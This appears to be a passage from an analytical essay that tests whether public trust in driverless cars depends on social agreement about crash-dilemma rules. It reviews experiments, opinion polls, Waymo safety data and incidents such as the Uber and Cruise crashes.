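In the indirect method, participants saw crashes in which a driver had already swerved into one group to save another, and rated each decision from one to five stars. Some participants read that the driver was human, others read that it was an AI, and a third group rated decisions by both. On average, the AI's decisions got about 0.1 stars more than the human's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

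In the direct method, participants rated how far they agreed that experienced human drivers, or driverless cars, should be allowed to make ethical decisions. The average rating was 3.7 stars for the drivers and 3.0 for the cars.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suspected that people answering the direct question were thinking about what society would accept, so they told some participants to give their personal opinion "regardless of what society may think". The gap between humans and cars shrank from about 0.8 stars to 0.4. When they asked others for society's opinion, the gap stayed at about 0.8. They conclude that people mostly answer the general question by giving what they think is society's opinion.

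This analysis assumes that the extra phrase can change answers about cars but not about human drivers. If asking for a personal opinion also makes people more generous towards human drivers, the real gap may have shrunk by less than half.

The two methods also measure different things, since the star ratings mainly show what people think of the outcome and the direct question shows what they think of the decider. A person can think that swerving was right and still object to software having the power to decide. So the lack of bias in the ratings doesn't refute Bigman and Gray, who asked about the decider, but it does suggest that once a car has acted, people judge its choice much as they would judge a driver's.

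### The missing test

All these experiments vary the car's rule, who decides, or how the car talks. None varies whether society has agreed on the rule, which is the condition premise 4 is about. An American who trusts a casualty-minimising car more in an experiment may simply like the rule. Her answer doesn't show whether she would trust the same car less if she knew the country was arguing about its rule.

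A second experiment by Caro-Burnett and Kaneko comes closest. In it, 563 participants in Japan, the United States, Bolivia and India rated decisions by an AI driver. Before the ratings, one group voted in a mock referendum on whether to allow AI to make ethical decisions and was always told that the proposal had passed. Another group read that the government had already allowed it. A control group only rated the decisions.

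Across all four countries together, neither the vote nor the government's announcement had a clear effect on ratings. But in Japan and the United States, the vote raised ratings by 0.28 stars, while the announcement had no clear effect. In Bolivia and India, the vote lowered ratings by 0.22 stars and the announcement lowered them by 0.15. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suggest that people's trust in their political institutions carries over to the machine.

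In Japan and the United States, participants who had voted against the AI and lost rated its decisions 0.17 stars higher than the control group did. Those who rejected the government's announcement rated them 0.28 stars lower, though that difference could be due to chance. This is what one would expect if a fair procedure can win over people who dislike the result.

This evidence is weak, though. Voting no and rejecting the advice of government experts are different acts, so the two groups of opponents may not be the same sort of people. The researchers also calculated their margins of error from only four locations, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. And participants voted on whether an AI may decide at all, without learning which rule it would follow or how many people supported that rule.

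Research outside traffic hints that perceived agreement affects trust. Everett and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Makovi and colleagues, whose title states that trust in groups of humans and machines "depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms". But norms of cooperation differ greatly from rules for deciding who dies in a crash.

A direct test would give everyone the same car, with the same safety record and decision rule, and change only what they read about how widely the rule is accepted.

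| Group | What participants read about the rule | One rule for all cars? | Do people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most citizens support it, and the law requires it | Yes | On the rule |
| 2 | Citizens are split, but parliament voted for it and the law requires it | Yes | At most on the procedure |
| 3 | Citizens are split, and each company chooses its own rule | No | No |
| 4 | Nothing about public opinion or the law | Not stated | Not stated |

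A fifth group would read about the car but not about any crash, to show how much the mere topic of crashes lowers confidence. Researchers should ask participants which rule they prefer several weeks before the experiment, so that the question doesn't prime them. After the reading, they should measure performance trust, moral trust and willingness to ride separately, and ask participants to answer as pedestrians too.

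Premise 4 predicts the least trust in group 3. If groups 1 and 2 both have more trust than group 3, a law is enough, even without public agreement on the rule. If only group 1 has more, people want agreement, which legislation alone won't produce. If groups 1 to 4 all have about the same level of trust, the premise is probably wrong, at least for people reading about cars. The researchers could repeat the test with a rule that participants dislike, to see whether a vote in parliament makes it easier to accept.

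Such an experiment wouldn't be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of its five groups, it would need about 400 people in each, or 2,000 in all. If 30% of the population dislikes the rule, studying only those people would mean recruiting about 1,300 participants per group.

The descriptions would also have to be believable, and preferably true. Researchers could base them on real surveys, because accurate summaries of these can sound very different. For example, they could tell one group that about three quarters of the choices in the Moral Machine experiment spared the younger side, and another that people are divided over whether cars should consider age at all.

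## What public confidence has followed in practice

Nobody has run that experiment, but driverless taxis have gone into daily service without any general rule for dilemma cases. This allows a rougher test of premise 4, that the public won't trust such machines until there is a shared standard. If the premise is right, people should avoid the taxis or at least be wary of them. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 trips a week, so people aren't avoiding its cars, but most are wary of them.

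### Busy cars and a wary public

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be in a driverless car. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a larger University of Texas survey from the TBD National Center, found that about 7% of adults had ridden in a driverless car and 81% knew that driverless taxis existed.

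A driverless taxi company can do well even where most people distrust its cars. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal. They preferred a human driver to a driverless car by 78% to 9%, but 9% of American adults is more than 20 million people. (In Britain two months later, the split was 85% to 6%.) Ridership therefore disproves only the strongest reading of premise 4, that people will refuse to ride until the moral question is settled. A milder reading is that most people will keep distrusting the cars until then. The polls are consistent with that reading, but they would be equally consistent with worries about mechanical safety, such as whether the brakes work.

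In Pew's survey, 40% of the people who had already taken a driverless ride gave one of the two most comfortable answers, but only 5% of everyone else did. Riding may make people more comfortable, but people who like the idea are also more likely to book a ride. By Pew's figures, about 30% of people who are extremely or very comfortable have had a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If people who were already comfortable were about ten times as likely to try it, the whole gap could exist without anyone having changed their mind. To find out how much riding changes people's minds, researchers would have to give free rides to a random group and question everyone before and after.

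### Whether anyone mentions moral rules

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026). Unease prevailed in nearly every country, though 43% of Singaporeans were positive. A companion survey, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

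Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons feared job losses most. That is a moral objection of a kind, but no rule for how the cars make life-or-death choices would address it. The insurance comparison site Go.Compare surveyed 2,000 British adults in January 2026. Nearly a third said they would avoid driverless taxis because they oppose replacing human drivers with machines, according to Visavadia (2026) in *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon*.

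Five of the eight countries belong to the EU, which forbids carmakers to put passengers first, while Britain and the United States have no such rule. People in the five EU countries were still mostly uncomfortable. This crude comparison is weak evidence against premise 4, since hardly anyone will have heard of the rule and the countries differ in many other ways.

Polls like these can record only the worries that the pollster listed. Two surveys have published their full lists: GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), for which YouGov questioned 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which covered 1,112 Americans. Neither list included an answer about whom the car would hit. An earlier British survey by Quotezone, another insurance comparison site, did include one. It covered 1,000 adults, according to Swansea Bay News' *Public scepticism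 grows as UK prepares for driverless cars by 2026*.

| Survey | Most common worries | Answer about dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLA, London, June 2026 (up to three answers) | Unexpected situations 48%, collisions 41%, system failure 39% | Not offered |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 (any number of answers) | Malfunctions 59%, job losses 59%, unexpected situations 53% | Not offered |
| Quotezone, Britain, 2025 | Safety 24%, technical failure 18%, lack of human control 17% | 10% |

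In the London survey, only 1% chose "other", so few people seem to have felt a strong need to add a concern that wasn't listed. But a Londoner worried about the brake-failure case could have ticked "unexpected situations" instead. The 48% who chose that option may include some of these people, and there is no way to tell how many.

In the Quotezone survey reported in Visavadia (2025), *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, 10% of people chose "ethical dilemmas in emergencies" and 11% chose insurance and liability. The seven published answers add up to 100%, so each person apparently named one main worry, and more people may have dilemmas as their second or third. On the other hand, some people may have thought of dilemmas only because they saw the phrase on the list. Some of the 10% presumably object to a machine making the decision at all, as Bigman and Gray's participants did, and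 would still object if parliament passed a rule.

Comparing demographic groups gives another reason to doubt that moral disagreement causes most of the unease. In YouGov's American survey, 41% of women were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 24% of men, as were 47% of people over 65, compared with 26% of those under 30. Yet among the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors, men and women gave much the same answers, as did old and young. If clashing values caused the worry, groups that differ so much in worry would probably differ more in values.

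### Waymo's safety record

Most of the worries on these lists are about whether the car works, and there is a good deal of evidence on that. By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a third of them in Phoenix. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

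A company's analysis of its own product deserves some suspicion, but an outside study found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

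The 64 crashes amount to about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 75%, allowing for chance alone. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The data end in 2024, according to CBT News, before Waymo drove most of its miles.

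These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the software. Waymo's cars are newer than average, and the company decides where they go and in what weather. The human figures include drunk drivers and worn tyres. The record shows that a Waymo crashes less than the human-driven cars around it, which is what matters to a pedestrian, but the vehicle and the choice of roads may explain part of the difference. The record also can't show much yet about deaths, or about dilemma cases, which are rarer still. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average driving would have killed only about three people over Waymo's whole distance.

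### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November. In the other, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, and a driver's video of it spread online.

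Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, but it stopped using freeways everywhere. This affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

A car can crash far less than people do and still make mistakes that hardly any sober person would make. The regulator complained that the incursions kept recurring after Waymo had taken corrective action. Its concern was the cars' performance and whether the company could fix its faults, not whom the cars would spare. The ban can't explain the results of the eight-country survey, because the press had reported them several days before the state announced the ban on 17 November.

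### What serious crashes did to opinion

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In an American Automobile Association poll a few months earlier, 63% of drivers had said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018 the figure was 73%. The Uber crash may have caused the increase, but this is hard to establish with much confidence. A Tesla driver had also died that March with his car's Autopilot switched on, and the share of drivers who were afraid had fallen from 78% to 63% during 2017 without any comparable event to explain it.

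The second case is stranger. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The Association's poll found 68% of drivers afraid at the start of 2023 and 66% at the start of 2024, so the crash left no visible mark on national opinion. (San Franciscans may have reacted quite differently.)

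California regulators suspended Cruise's permits within the month, partly because they concluded that the company had misrepresented what the car did. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxis at the end of 2024. This failure of moral trust concerned the maker's honesty rather than any decision rule. A law on whom a car should hit would not have prevented it, but a prompt and complete report might have saved the company.

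More recently, Americans have become slightly warmer toward driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 26% were enthusiastic about them in March 2025. YouGov got 25% that September and 32% in May 2026. The last rise is a little more than sampling error would usually produce, and it came despite videos from December 2025 of stalled Waymos clustered at junctions after a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Slotkin (2026) points out in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that none of them crashed. The United States adopted no rule for dilemma cases in those months, so a new shared standard can't have caused the rise, and nobody has shown what did.

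### Why people want machines to be safer than drivers

Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and most of those deaths never make the national news. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about safety, blames vanity for the harsher standard applied to self-driving cars. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, had already made a similar argument.

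Suppose a woman believes that she crashes half as often as the average driver. A car that crashes 30% less often than average seems to her less safe than her own driving. If all drivers believe the same about themselves, they will all reject a car that would have prevented 30% of their crashes.

Some people surely distrust driverless cars because they overrate their own driving, but this can't be the main reason for the present unease. When YouGov asked Americans in May 2026 which was safer to ride in, 72% chose a car they drove themselves and 8% chose a driverless car. If overconfidence were the main reason, the answers should be very different when someone else is driving, but 65% still thought a car driven by an average person was safer, and 7% chose the driverless car.

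Ordinary overconfidence also wouldn't lead someone who believed Waymo's figures to think she was a safer driver than its cars. They have 82% fewer injury crashes, so she would have to believe she has less than a fifth as many as the average driver. More likely, most people haven't heard the figures or don't accept them, or were thinking of driverless cars in general, some of which may be much worse than Waymo's. In the same survey, 34% expected widespread use of the cars to increase deaths and injuries on the road, and 21% expected a decrease.

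Some of the extra demand is reasonable, too. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine tenths crash about 44% less than the average. They would be right to refuse a car that was only 30% better than average, even though the country would gain if the worst tenth switched. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet at once, while human carelessness doesn't. Neither is a reason to demand perfection, and an 82% reduction is well above the 44% that the safer drivers would need.

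### Who gets the blame

After the Uber crash, investigators found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. The operator who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Experiments suggest that the public would often divide the blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues had people read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be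 too lenient on faulty software.

A robotaxi has no driver to blame for an accident. The company is the obvious target, but *Not in Control, but Liable?* found in experiments that some of the blame may fall on the passenger. Uncertainty about who is liable bothers people more visibly than moral dilemmas do. In YouGov's American survey, 40% listed "liability confusion after accidents" as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

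### Whether distrust spreads to other AI

If a notorious crash also made people distrust medical software, leaving the rule unsettled could do harm well beyond roads. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found that reading about one AI assistant's immoral behaviour made people think worse of AI assistants as a group, and in their second experiment this happened for AI but not for humans. But they measured opinions immediately after people read a short text, and they studied assistants rather than cars.

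In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers from roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them. Americans were more uneasy than average about the cars but close to average on surgery, which is hard to explain if distrust of one use simply spreads to the other. Yet Japanese and South Korean respondents were relatively comfortable with both, and Filipinos were the most concerned about both, so something more general also seems to affect attitudes. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and concluded that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for.

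Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country. In the Moral Machine, too, people disagreed more within countries than between them. Still, in the type of model that Bautista and colleagues used, 6% would mean that the share of people uneasy about driverless cars typically falls between 46% and 68%, depending on the country.

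General worry about AI is widespread. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI's risks. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published a month later, found that half of Britons nevertheless use it every week. Neither poll shows whether driverless cars contribute to this worry. Even if the people most worried about AI were also the most worried about driverless cars, the cars might have caused their worry about AI, that worry might have made them distrust the cars, or they might just distrust large technology companies. To find out whether distrust spreads from cars to other AI, pollsters would have to question the same people about both before and after a serious crash, so they would have to start without knowing when one would happen.
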